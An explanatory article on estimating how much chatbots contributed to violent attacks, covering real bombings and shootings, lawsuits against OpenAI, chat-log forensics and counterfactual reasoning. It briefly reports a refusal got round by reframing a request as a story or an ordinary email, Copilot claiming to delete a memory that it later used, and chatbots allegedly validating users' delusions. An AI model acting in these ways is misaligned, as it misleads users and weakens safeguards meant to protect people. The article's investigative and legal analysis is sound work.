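# Estimating how far AI assistance contributed to a violent attack

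## What has to be attributed, and who needs the answer

A few of the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT have gone on to commit violent attacks. When police find an attacker's conversations with a chatbot, someone has to estimate how much the chatbot contributed to the attack, given that the attacker might have found the same help elsewhere. That work draws on criminal investigation, tort law (the civil law under which injured people sue those they hold responsible) and statistical reasoning about cause and effect.

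An attacker can use a chatbot without needing it. They may ask about something they already know, would have learned from a friend the next day, or never put to use. They may also get the one piece of information they were missing. The conversations can look much the same in all of these cases, so a log full of alarming questions is weaker evidence of the chatbot's contribution than it seems when first reported.

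### Two bombings

On New Year's Day 2025 a rented Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, had shot himself inside it just before the blast. Fortune (2025) reported that seven people had minor injuries and the hotel was almost undamaged. The following week the local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, announced that Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT about materials and purchases while planning the attack. McMahill called this a "game changer" and the first case he knew of on US soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a particular device, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given only information that was already public and had warned against illegal activity.

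Both statements can be true, but neither establishes how much the AI contributed. McMahill was describing Livelsberger's use of it. OpenAI was describing the availability of the information, which is more relevant but still not enough, since plenty of information is public that a given person would not have found, understood or trusted in the time he had. Livelsberger's background suggests a smaller contribution, because a Special Forces soldier probably started with more relevant knowledge, and more colleagues to ask, than most people typing such questions. At the time of the announcement, officials did not know what had set off the explosion, and thought it could have been the muzzle flash of his gun. If so, what he had read may have played no part in the detonation itself.

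Judging whether the use of an AI system made a difference means comparing what happened with an alternative that did not happen, called the baseline. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if one thing had been different, such as "Had ChatGPT refused, Livelsberger would have used a search engine" or "Had ChatGPT refused, he would have given up". A system's marginal contribution is how much it changed the probability or severity of the harm relative to the baseline. This can be large, zero, or even negative, because a chatbot that gives bad advice may displace a better source.

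Any estimate needs a stated baseline. If the alternative is the same chatbot refusing, the attacker can still use every rival chatbot and the web, whereas in a world with no chatbots he has only the tools available in 2021. The marginal contribution will usually be larger in the second comparison because fewer substitutes remain, so two people who disagree about how much "AI" contributed may simply be using different baselines. The harm needs to be stated too. McMahill thought that Livelsberger had probably planned a more damaging attack and that the truck's steel sides had absorbed much of the force. The harm to be explained in Las Vegas is the seven minor injuries, not the attack he may have intended.

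The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025 allegedly involved a human helper. Guy Edward Bartkus drove a car bomb to the clinic, killing himself and injuring others. The next month federal prosecutors charged another man, Daniel Park, with providing material support to a terrorist. They alleged, in the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, that Park had shipped Bartkus large quantities of an explosive precursor. According to the one sentence about AI in the same account, Bartkus had used an AI chat application to research powerful explosions three days before Park came to stay in January 2025. Park stayed for two weeks, during which the men allegedly ran "experiments" in a garage.

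According to SAN's *Fertility clinic bombing suspect dies in federal custody*, prosecutors dated the first of Park's purchases and shipments to October 2022, more than two years before those chats. Agents who searched Park's home found handwritten notes on explosives, Ky Free Press reported. Park died in custody weeks after the charge, so no jury weighed this evidence.

If the allegations are right, Bartkus without the chatbot would still have had the chemicals, a collaborator with notes of his own, and almost four months to prepare. Without Park as a supplier, he would have had some answers from the chatbot but a much harder job getting materials. On that evidence, Park looks like a much bigger contributor than the chatbot. The chatbot may still have saved Bartkus time or corrected a mistake, and the way to find out is to compare the conversations with what the two men did next. Both could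 have contributed, and their shares need not add up to 100%, because a bomb can depend on both materials and know-how.

### Four kinds of alleged contribution

Officials in Las Vegas and Palm Springs talked mostly about information, but people who sue chatbot companies allege much more. Their claims fall roughly into four kinds: that the chatbot supplied information, that it helped to plan, that it encouraged the user or reinforced a belief, and that the company failed to refuse, ban or report. These claims should be assessed separately, because a baseline that suits one can be useless for another.

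When an AI gave the attacker information, the comparison is with the next source they would have turned to, which might be a search engine, a manual, a rival chatbot or a friend. The AI's contribution depends on how quickly that source would have produced an answer, whether the answer would have been correct, and whether this attacker could have followed it. OpenAI's reply about Las Vegas is partly persuasive for this kind of help.

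The argument that the information was already public has less force against help with planning, because a plan made entirely of public facts still has to be put together. The fair comparison is with the plan the attacker would have made alone or with an accomplice. Even if an attack would have happened anyway, the help may have changed its timing or the number of casualties. James Gates, a North Carolina man, alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife draw up a detailed plan to kill him, according to the Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill*. OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with police. Gates also alleges that the chatbot acted as an "echo chamber" while the marriage broke down, but that is a claim of the next kind and would need separate proof.

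Where the allegation is that a chatbot reinforced a belief, the useful comparison is with the same person, in the same state of mind, talking to a chatbot that disagreed, to a relative, or to nobody. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Lawyers for his estate allege that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. A search engine is the wrong baseline here because no public web page would have told Soelberg that about his own mother. His belief might have hardened anyway, as some do with no chatbot involved, and that makes this kind of contribution the hardest to estimate in either direction.

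Soelberg's case also shows why the outcome has to be specified. The Daily Journal (2026) reported that a state-court suit centres on whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing of his mother, and a federal suit on whether it contributed to his suicide. The answers could differ even though the conversations are the same, because a belief that his mother was spying on him bears more directly on her death than on his.

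The last kind concerns what a company did not do. The baseline is a world in which the provider (the company that runs the service and holds its account records) refused the request, closed the account or called the police. These actions have quite different effects. After a refusal, the user can rephrase or go to another service. A banned user may open another account. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that the future Tumbler Ridge school shooter did this after OpenAI deactivated the shooter's first account. A report to the police brings in other people, so the estimate also has to cover what they would have done with it.

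*AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (Lior, 2026) argues that the question in such cases is whether the company knew someone was in danger and did enough to warn people. A company could fail to do enough even if its chatbot taught the attacker nothing.

Complaints usually allege more than one kind of contribution. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI whose plaintiffs allege, among other things, that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs and gave people information about how to harm themselves, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarizes the harms that state attorneys general allege in newer suits as including "promoting, assisting with, or failing to discourage violence".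 Showing that the information was already on the web answers only one part of such a complaint.

### Who is asking

An investigator, a judge and a legislator could agree on every fact about an attack and still give different answers about whether the chatbot contributed, because they need the answer for different purposes.

The investigator wants to know what the attacker asked, what the chatbot returned, what the attacker did with it and who else helped. Much of this requires no counterfactual. For example, an investigator can establish that Bartkus asked about explosions on a certain day without taking a view on what he would have done otherwise.

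A court has the narrower job of deciding whether one defendant is liable for one harm. Lawyers split the causal part of that decision into factual cause and scope of liability. Conduct is a factual cause if it helped bring about the harm, whether or not the law attaches liability to it. The usual test, called the but-for test, asks whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's conduct. Scope of liability, also called proximate or legal cause, then limits which factually caused harms a defendant is liable for.

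A taxi driver who unknowingly takes a gunman to the scene may be a but-for cause of the attack, but hardly anyone would hold the driver liable. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a similar argument by OpenAI, which has told a Florida federal court that it could not have known what the Florida State University shooter planned and had no duty to warn. A company can make that argument whether or not its chatbot made a difference to the attack.

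Courts also need a rule for how sure to be. In most civil cases, the claimant has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, which American lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence and Canadian lawyers a balance of probabilities. In a criminal case, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, a much higher standard that the law doesn't define with a number. Both standards may apply to chatbot companies. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and opened a criminal investigation into it, according to *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026).

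The civil standard sets how confident a jury must be, though it is easy to misread as a rule about how much the defendant contributed. If, to use invented figures, a jury is 60% sure the attack would not have happened without the chatbot, it can find factual cause even if the attacker's own part was far larger. It cannot do so on the but-for test if it is 90% sure that the chatbot helped a little and equally sure that the same harm would have followed anyway.

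A policymaker wants to know how much harm a rule would prevent across many potential attackers, so differences too small to win a lawsuit can matter a lot. Suppose 100 people each attempt an attack, and 40 would succeed without a chatbot but 50 succeed with one. A rule that took away the chatbot's help would prevent ten successful attacks. But suppose a victim of one of the 50 successful attacks sues, and the jury has only these figures. If the help never caused an attempt to fail, the chance that this attack would have failed without the chatbot is ten in 50, or 20%. The victim has to show a chance above 50%, so a victim of any of the 50 attacks would lose.

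The legislature could be right to pass the rule even if every one of those juries was right to find for the company. The legislature would also have to weigh things that a jury can mostly ignore, such as the burden of more refusals on ordinary users and the attackers who would move to a service the rule doesn't cover.

### The lawsuits so far

By 4 September 2026, OpenAI was fighting more than 50 suits over psychological harm, injury or death, according to Harrison Dupré's count. That total reflects the number of plaintiffs more than the number of attacks. Thirty of the suits were new filings from Tumbler Ridge, where families had already filed seven in April, and many of the others concern suicide or self-harm.

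In mid-October, eight state attorneys general and four private individuals filed further suits within a day over alleged harms from ChatGPT, as Bernard and Hendrix record. A proposed class action that week concerned children's data. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that Florida had already sued in June and British Columbia in September. The total against OpenAI was therefore more than 60 suits, ten of them brought by governments.

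Eight states have sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims about safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). In principle, a state could win on that charge without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular attack. OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

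As of 25 October 2026, no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of court records published by an app maker. That is a weak source for so broad a claim, but the claim is consistent with the slow pace of the California litigation. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that in late July the judge there was only beginning to plan how to proceed with cases that could last years.

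The most substantial ruling came in a case about a suicide. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes a companion chatbot, over the death of her 14-year-old son, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go forward. As Rinkerman points out, ruling that a complaint is adequate does not establish that its allegations are true. The parties then settled, and Garcia's case ended in October 2026 without a trial on what had caused her son's death.

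## Collecting and reading the chat record

An attacker's conversations with a chatbot may survive on a phone, on a laptop and on the provider's servers, and each copy can be lost separately. Investigators first have to secure the copies, which is mostly ordinary police work with a few new difficulties. The methods for interpreting the conversations are much less settled.

### Preserving devices and accounts

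After Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) applied for their first search warrants within a day. Nine days later they applied to search the contents of the shooter's devices. Police wanted texts, emails, location history, internet history, social media activity and account data from six phones and laptops, according to MacMahon and Holliday's *New Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation* (2026). A search that broad should turn up web searches and traces of any chatbot the shooter used in a browser. But a warrant to search a phone doesn't by itself oblige a company in California to hand over data on its servers.

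*Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (Wanniarachchi Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) applies the standard steps for a seized computer to a machine on which the researchers had played the suspect. They logged a case number and collection time for each item, captured the computer's working memory, made a bit-by-bit copy of its drive and analysed the copies. They also computed hashes, short strings derived from a file that change if anyone alters it.

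Text that ChatGPT had written was still in working memory after the researchers removed the app, as long as nobody had restarted the computer. Traces in the Windows registry, a database of system settings, survived even a shutdown, but they mainly show that the app had been there. An officer who switches off a laptop to keep it safe may therefore destroy the more useful evidence. The experiment used one unencrypted Windows machine and evidence that the researchers had planted, so it shows that text can survive deletion but not how often it does.

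Account data requires a separate request. The Stored Communications Act, a US law of 1986, governs when communications providers may disclose users' data. It also lets police require a provider to keep existing records for 90 days while they seek a warrant. People who plan to sue can send the company a letter reminding it of its duty to keep evidence.

Delay can mean that chat records are lost. In the copyright litigation between OpenAI and the New York Times and other publishers, the deletion of chat logs first came up in court in January 2025, but the magistrate judge didn't order OpenAI to keep output it would otherwise have deleted until May (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order applied only from then on, so it couldn't recover anything deleted in the meantime. That general duty ended in October 2025, although OpenAI still had to hold what it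 had already saved, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2025) in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. Some business customers' chats couldn't be saved at all, because OpenAI's zero-retention service stores neither prompts nor answers, according to a company statement that Willison quotes.

Some chatbots store "saved memories" separately from the chat history. These are facts about the user that carry over into new conversations. In an example from *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a user asked Microsoft's Copilot to remove a sensitive fact. Copilot deleted the fact from the saved memories and said it would not retain it, but a later answer referred to it anyway because it was still in the chat history. Investigators should ask for both the saved memories and the chat history, because a memory saved in March may explain an otherwise puzzling answer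 in June.

### Getting the provider's records

American police generally need a warrant to get the conversations, which means persuading a judge that there is probable cause to believe they contain evidence of a crime. A subpoena is easier to get but usually yields only account details. Victims who sue rely on civil discovery, the stage before trial in which each side has to give the other relevant documents. Discovery can also produce the company's internal emails about an account, but it can take years.

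The publishers' case has already tested how much a provider must hand over. OpenAI proposed to search its logs for conversations involving the publishers and produce only those. Wang refused and ordered it to produce all 20 million logs at issue, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI (2025) had told the court that this would be "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered". Stein answered that users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company, the National Law Review reported. After an attack, the request usually concerns one user, who is often dead, so the objection about scale mostly doesn't apply.

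### The dispute over the Tumbler Ridge chats

In September 2026, as British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, Attorney General Niki Sharma announced that the company had refused the province's request for Van Rootselaar's chats. "We should all be asking them why," she added (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI responded to the suit by expressing sympathy and saying that it remained committed to working with governments and police.

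The province's independent privacy commissioner also sought information from OpenAI, according to Noovo Info's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). The commissioner first requested information about the company's policies and its applications' interactions with the shooter, then opened an investigation in June when OpenAI did not comply, and issued a binding order in September. The investigation covers, among other things, whether the chatbot's responses might influence behaviour. By the end of October, OpenAI had asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review the order.

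A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had asked the California court to dismiss dozens of the victims' claims. It argued partly that many witnesses and records were in British Columbia, where courts could more easily compel evidence, Weichel reported. That argument is reasonable for police, school and medical records but poor for the chats, which OpenAI itself holds and was declining to give to British Columbian authorities.

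On December 3, 2026, US District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the chat logs in the California suits. The logs were already before the court, but OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted them sealed from public view. Corley ruled that they had not given specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the tradition of public access to court records, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She found a "blanket" request particularly inappropriate because the press had already published many of the exchanges.

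OpenAI's privacy arguments for sealing failed largely because no one whose interests it invoked had supported them. It pointed to British Columbia's privacy law and the RCMP's continuing investigation, but neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for sealing, and the province opposed it. Corley noted that the motions had been pending for over a month and no person or body in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. She also rejected the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's responses to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems were a central issue in the cases.

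Corley held that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. The Act generally bars the providers it covers from disclosing the content of users' communications, with an exception for warrants but none for civil subpoenas. If it covered chatbots, victims of Tumbler Ridge and other attacks might need consent from the attacker, or from whoever controls a dead attacker's estate, before a provider could give them the chats. Corley's ruling leaves the question open, because a company can try again with a better argument that the Act applies. A later ruling that the Act does not apply would help victims but might also weaken the 90-day preservation demands that police send under it.

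The judge set the release for December 8, with narrow redactions, and held back the exchanges about weapons and explosives. The parties have 14 days to meet about a proposal for filing those exchanges under seal. Withholding them has an obvious safety rationale, but it means the public will see much of the evidence about encouragement and little of the evidence about technical help. The court will therefore be better placed than the press to assess technical help.

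### Checking that the record is genuine and complete

To authenticate a record, American courts require only enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party presenting it claims. Someone estimating causation should want stronger evidence. The best check is to compare the provider's copy with an export from the user's account and with traces on the user's devices. Wanniarachchi Kankanamge and colleagues examined an account export and found timestamps and details of shared files as well as the text of the conversation. A matching hash proves that a file has not changed since someone computed the hash, but it can't reveal earlier edits. A screenshot without the underlying file is even weaker evidence.

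Asking the chatbot the same question again won't recover a missing answer. Chatbots can give different answers to identical prompts, and the provider may have replaced the model. A chatbot's answers also depend on its standing instructions, which can be hard to recover. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examined OpenClaw, an AI agent that can use software tools as well as chat, and found that a session's full instructions and tool list might not be stored. Investigators could approximate them from dated backups and from log entries made just after the session began. Since nothing explicitly tied those entries to the session, a report that relies on them should label the link as an inference.

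Investigators also have to establish who was typing. A login from the attacker's phone at 2 a.m. is good evidence that it was the attacker, much better than a login from a shared family computer.

The same details help to link accounts. Van Rootselaar opened a second account after OpenAI banned the first, and a record without the second could miss later planning. Investigators can look for a shared phone number, payment card or device identifier, or for a conversation in one account that continues one from another. A shared IP address alone is weak evidence, because everyone in a house may use the same one. Providers hold most of this information, so the request should ask for all linked accounts and the basis for each link.

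Investigators also need search history, messages, library loans and records from other chatbots, which show what the attacker already knew and where else he tended to look for information. Models that run on the user's own computer are the hardest of these sources to trace. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) tested three popular programs for running such models on Windows and Linux. Some setups left whole conversations on the disk, some left only the user's prompts, and some left nothing. An investigator who recovers only the prompts can see what the attacker asked but not whether the answers helped.

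### One timeline

The next step is to put chats, searches, purchases, journeys, messages to other people and the steps of the attack into one chronological list. Each entry needs its source and a note of how precise its time is. A receipt may be exact to the minute, while a friend's memory of "some time in the spring" could be off by weeks.

Time zones are a serious source of error. Many computer logs use Coordinated Universal Time, which is seven hours ahead of Tumbler Ridge in winter, so a chat there at six in the evening would carry the next day's date. If an investigator combines these logs with shop receipts in local time without converting the times, a purchase made after a chat can appear to come before it.

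The order of events can rule out some claims about AI's contribution. In Palm Springs, Park's alleged shipments began long before the AI research that prosecutors described, so that research can't have prompted the first of them. It could still have affected what Bartkus did with the material. The order of events is much less useful for confirming that AI contributed, because an attacker who asks a question the day before acting may have already decided what to do.

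### Coding each exchange

Coding means labelling every exchange with the same set of labels, so that a reader can check the analyst's judgement. Four questions are enough to start with: what the user asked, what the chatbot answered or refused, whether the user already knew the information, and whether the attack followed that information. The table below gives an invented example.

| Time | Request | Response | Already known? | Did he act on it? |
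|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 21:10 | Opening hours of a public building | Correct hours | Yes: he searched for them on 27 February | He arrived while it was open, as any visitor would |
| 9 March, 23:40 | Help with planning an assault | Refusal | Unknown | No sign |
| 9 March, 23:52 | The same request, framed as a short story | Partial answer | Unknown | His notes from 10 March repeat one element |
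| 15 March, 02:05 | Whether a former employer had wronged him | Agreement, with no questions | He held the belief by January, according to an email | His farewell letter repeats the chatbot's wording |
| 20 March, 18:30 | Train times | An out-of-date timetable | No sign | A station camera filmed him waiting for a train that no longer ran |

The train is the clearest case of the attacker relying on the chatbot, because he copied a mistake that a current timetable would not have contained. In this case, the chatbot also hindered him. The table can show that he used the chatbot, but not whether it contributed to the attack. The opening hours count for almost nothing here, though they look sinister in a news report.

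The two exchanges on 9 March need to be read together. An analyst who counted refusals would record one and miss that the user got part of what he wanted twelve minutes later. Wanniarachchi Kankanamge and colleagues saw this on a small scale when ChatGPT refused to write a phishing email (one meant to trick people into giving up their passwords) but complied when they asked for an ordinary email with the same specifications.

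"Already known?" is the hardest column to fill in. A dated search or an old notebook can establish that the attacker already knew something, and sometimes the wording of a question suggests it, since people who ask whether a specific figure is right have usually seen it somewhere. It is nearly impossible to prove that the attacker didn't know something, so a summary of the table should never change "no sign" to "no".

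Two people should code the exchanges separately, but the raw percentage on which they agree can make their coding look more reliable than it is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two coders agree on 90 of 100 exchanges, and that each marks ten as "acted on" and the rest as "not acted on". Coders who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. The case depends on the exchanges marked "acted on", and these coders would have both chosen that label for only five.

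### Reconstructing a state of mind

Investigators can learn little from codes and timestamps about why someone attacked. When the attacker is dead, they can use psychological autopsy, which reconstructs a dead person's state of mind from records and from interviews with people who knew them. Edwin Shneidman and his colleagues developed it in Los Angeles in the 1950s to help the coroner decide whether unclear deaths were suicides. If a chatbot is said to have reinforced a belief, this method can help date the belief. Investigators can ask whether relatives heard it before the first chat, and whether it became more detailed or more certain afterwards.

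Inferring a dead person's motive from their writings can be unreliable. After an explosion killed 47 sailors on the battleship USS Iowa in 1989, the US Navy blamed one of the dead, Clayton Hartwig, partly because of an FBI analysis of his personality and writings. The FBI's analysts had worked from letters and interviews, much as someone studying an attacker would. Congress asked a panel of psychologists to review the analysis, and most of them found its conclusions unsupported. Later tests suggested that the explosion could have been an accident, and in 1991 the Navy apologized to Hartwig's family.

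Chat logs have one advantage over interviews, because the user wrote them before anyone knew the outcome. Grieving relatives interviewed afterward search their memories for an explanation, and some have a lawsuit that depends on it. But people also joke, invent stories and test what a chatbot will do, so their messages don't always show what they believe. Analysts should be more confident that a user held a belief if it also appears in messages to friends.

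Investigators can also organize the chats using behavioral threat assessment, which police, schools and security services use to judge whether someone is moving towards violence. The path typically runs from a grievance to the idea of an attack, and then to planning and preparation. Placing each chat on this path helps distinguish a chatbot that might have fed a grievance from one that a committed attacker consulted about details. Assessors also look for "leakage", when the person reveals the intention to attack to somebody else.

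The method is useful for putting events in order but poor at showing that one stage had to lead to the next. Researchers derived much of it from people who attacked, but most people with a grievance, even those who talk about violence, never attack anyone. An attacker can also skip stages or return to earlier ones. Digital forensics is the most reliable of these approaches, but only for establishing what someone typed and when. Threat assessment depends more on judgement, and psychological autopsy is the weakest basis for a confident claim about cause.

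### How readings go wrong

The most common problem is that only selected excerpts are available. A complaint will quote the chatbot's worst answers and the company's press office will quote the chatbot's refusals, and both sets of quotes may be accurate. Much of what the public knew about Van Rootselaar's chats before Corley's order came from two articles in the magazine Mother Jones, at least one of which relied on unnamed sources. Signs of selection include missing timestamps, an answer without its prompt, and no indication of how many other exchanges there were.

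The US federal rules of evidence offer a partial remedy for selective quotation. When one side introduces part of a statement, the other can insist on any other part that in fairness belongs with it. Wang's refusal to let OpenAI hand over only the results of its own search also helps, although the case concerned copyright. A keyword search for weapons would miss a month of conversations in which a chatbot agreed with the user that everyone was against them.

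Hindsight bias is harder to spot because it affects honest readers. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war and told some of them how it had ended. Those who had been told gave higher odds to the ending they had heard, even though they were asked to estimate the chances of each outcome as if they did not know. A coder who knows that the user went on to kill people will be inclined to read a question about opening hours as reconnaissance.

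One test for hindsight bias is to mix the attacker's chats with those of similar users who harmed nobody, remove the names, and have coders rate them without knowing which are the attacker's. If the attacker's chats score much lower than they did when coders knew whose they were, hindsight explains much of the original rating. Coders may still recognize a famous case, and the other users have a real privacy interest. The National Law Review noted that courts in the copyright litigation expected companies to remove identifying details and use protective orders instead of withholding everything, which suggests that the privacy problem is manageable.

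The last error is to give the most credit to whichever source left the best records. A chatbot provider may have a timestamped log of every word. But two weeks of conversation in a garage, like the time Park and Bartkus spent together, leaves no transcript unless somebody records it, and a model on the attacker's own laptop may leave no record either.

Suppose an attacker relied on ten pieces of information, four from a chatbot and six from friends, books and a local model. The chatbot's log contains all four, but only one of the other six left a trace. An analyst who starts from the surviving records will credit the chatbot with four of five pieces, or 80%, when its true share is 40%. The analyst can avoid this error by starting from the attack, listing everything the attacker needed to know, then looking for a source for each item and leaving a blank where there isn't one. The chatbot can't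 be the source of the blank items if the chat record is complete, but it might be if the attacker had a second account that nobody has found.

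## Estimating what the attacker would have done without the system

After finding that a chatbot supplied some of what an attacker needed to know, an investigator still has to estimate what the attacker would have done if it hadn't. Nobody can observe that, so the best available answer is a probability. It depends mostly on which alternative the investigator considers and how likely this attacker was to have pursued it.

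### Choosing a baseline

For a claim against one company, the natural baseline is the same chatbot refusing the same request. The analyst assumes the attacker still has his phone, his plans and his friends, and works out what he would have turned to instead. Using another source or method when the first is unavailable is called substitution, and the better the substitute, the less the chatbot contributed.

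A rival chatbot is usually the closest substitute for the system. If it would have given the same answer, a refusal by the system would have delayed the attacker by a minute or two. The rival might also have refused, but testing its current version is a poor way to find out, because it may respond differently from the version available at the time.

Nobody can ban or report the user of a downloadable model, because it runs on his own computer. The model may still refuse because of its training, although users can undo much of that training. The attacker would also need a decent computer and the patience to set the model up, and someone who had only used a phone app might not have thought of using one.

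A search engine finds much of the same information, but the user has to choose between pages, reconcile them and apply them to his own situation. Another person can do that work for him and can also supply money or materials, as Park allegedly did in Palm Springs. But that person might be horrified and call the police. A chatbot used in place of a friend who might have reported him may therefore contribute more than its answers alone would suggest.

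The last possibility is that the attacker would have consulted no other source, and either gone ahead with what he already knew or given up. This assumption usually gives the largest estimate of the chatbot's contribution, which makes it useful as an upper bound, but it is rarely realistic for a simple factual question.

The table below uses invented figures for one attacker, whose chance of causing the harm with the chatbot's help was 60%.

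| Where he would have turned instead | Chance of the harm | Chatbot's contribution, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A rival chatbot | 60% | 0 |
| A downloadable model | 57% | 3 |
| A search engine | 52% | 8 |
| Another person | 35% | 25 |
| Nothing | 30% | 30 |

The table has no row for the case where the same chatbot refuses, because the attacker could then have done any of the things listed. The figure for that case is an average of the rows, weighted by how likely he was to do each.

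The choice of baseline can also hide a contribution that several companies make together. Suppose ten companies run chatbots that would all have answered the attacker's question. Each company can truthfully argue that its own refusal would have changed nothing, yet a law that made all ten refuse might have prevented the attack. A legislature considering such a law should compare the world as it is with one where every chatbot covered by the law refuses but people can still use the downloadable models they already have.

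### The marginal-risk framework

This comparison entered AI policy through a dispute over open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) are published so that anyone can download and run them. Researchers had shown that open models could give dangerous information. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) objected that such a demonstration meant little without a comparison, since an accurate description of a dangerous pathogen, for example, can also be found on the internet. They proposed measuring marginal risk, the extra risk that open models create relative to closed models, older technologies such as web search, or some other reference point.

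The framework has six steps. The analyst first describes the threat and who might carry it out, then the risk that exists without open models, and then the existing defences. The analyst next sets out the evidence of extra risk and how easily society could defend against it, and finally states the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that an incomplete study may still be correct, but isn't enough on its own to show that open models had increased the risk. People who cite the framework in a company's defence sometimes overlook this and treat a lack of evidence for extra risk as evidence that there is none.

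In their two worked examples, they judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically, since attackers already had tools for it, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had been making such images in Photoshop for years, but open models made it much easier for non-experts. Older tools were available in both cases, so their availability alone does not explain the different judgments.

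A policy brief by several of the same researchers had already recommended the comparison. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting held by Mozilla and Columbia University, summarized both the brief and the six steps. In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration organized its report on open models around marginal risk and recommended that the government monitor those models but not yet restrict them.

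The same reasoning now appears in lawsuits over past attacks, but it doesn't fit them perfectly. The framework is meant for assessing future misuse by many unknown people, some of them competent. After an attack there is one known attacker, and what he could have found matters much more than what an average attacker could have. Kapoor and colleagues also warned that the framework doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks, so it can't be used to decide whether a company should have released a model, still less whether the company should pay damages.

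### Public information and this attacker

Public information could have replaced the system's answer only if the attacker would have looked for it, found it, understood it and acted on it. A company that replies that an answer was already public usually doesn't address whether he would have done so. Suppose, with invented figures, that he had a 90% chance of finding the page, an 80% chance of understanding it once he had found it, and a 90% chance of acting on it once he had understood it. The chance that he would have done all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%.

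The time a chatbot saves the attacker is often the most important factor. It may answer in seconds a question that would otherwise take an evening of searching. This matters much more to someone acting in a rage that would have passed by morning than to someone with six months to prepare. Investigators should therefore compare the time saved with any deadline the attacker had, such as the date of an event he meant to attack or a relative's return home.

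A beginner gains more from a chatbot than a skilled attacker does, because it can explain an unfamiliar word, notice a mistake and adjust the explanation. News reports tend to imply the opposite, and more technical chats do look more alarming, but an attacker who could ask precise technical questions could probably have found the answers himself. Livelsberger's military background therefore pointed towards a small contribution from the chatbot.

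Money is seldom an obstacle to finding public information, though a laptop that can run a strong downloadable model is expensive. Effort can also be an obstacle, because people abandon tasks over surprisingly small amounts of it.

The risk of detection can raise or lower the estimate of how much a chatbot contributed. Someone afraid to ask a gun-shop assistant an odd question may be willing to type it to a chatbot, which then helps him get around a real obstacle. But typing it into an account that a company monitors may be riskier than reading a library book. OpenAI, for example, deactivated the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account. If a refusal leads an attacker to switch from a monitored chatbot to a model on his own laptop, he loses some convenience but becomes harder to catch.

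The best evidence of what the attacker would have done without the system is what he did when a source didn't give him what he wanted. If the chat record shows three refusals and the browser history shows a search after each, he would likely have turned to other sources. An attacker who dropped a subject whenever the chatbot refused was probably less inclined to look elsewhere. Most records will contain only a few such episodes, and some will contain none.

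### The calculation

Let p1 be the probability of the harm with the chatbot's assistance, as a well-informed observer would have judged it just after the chatbot helped and before the attack. p1 is not 1 merely because the attack happened, just as a winning lottery ticket did not have a 100% chance of winning.

Let p0 be the probability of the harm without the assistance. It has two parts, because the attacker might or might not have found a substitute:

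p0 = s × p_alt + (1 − s) × p_none

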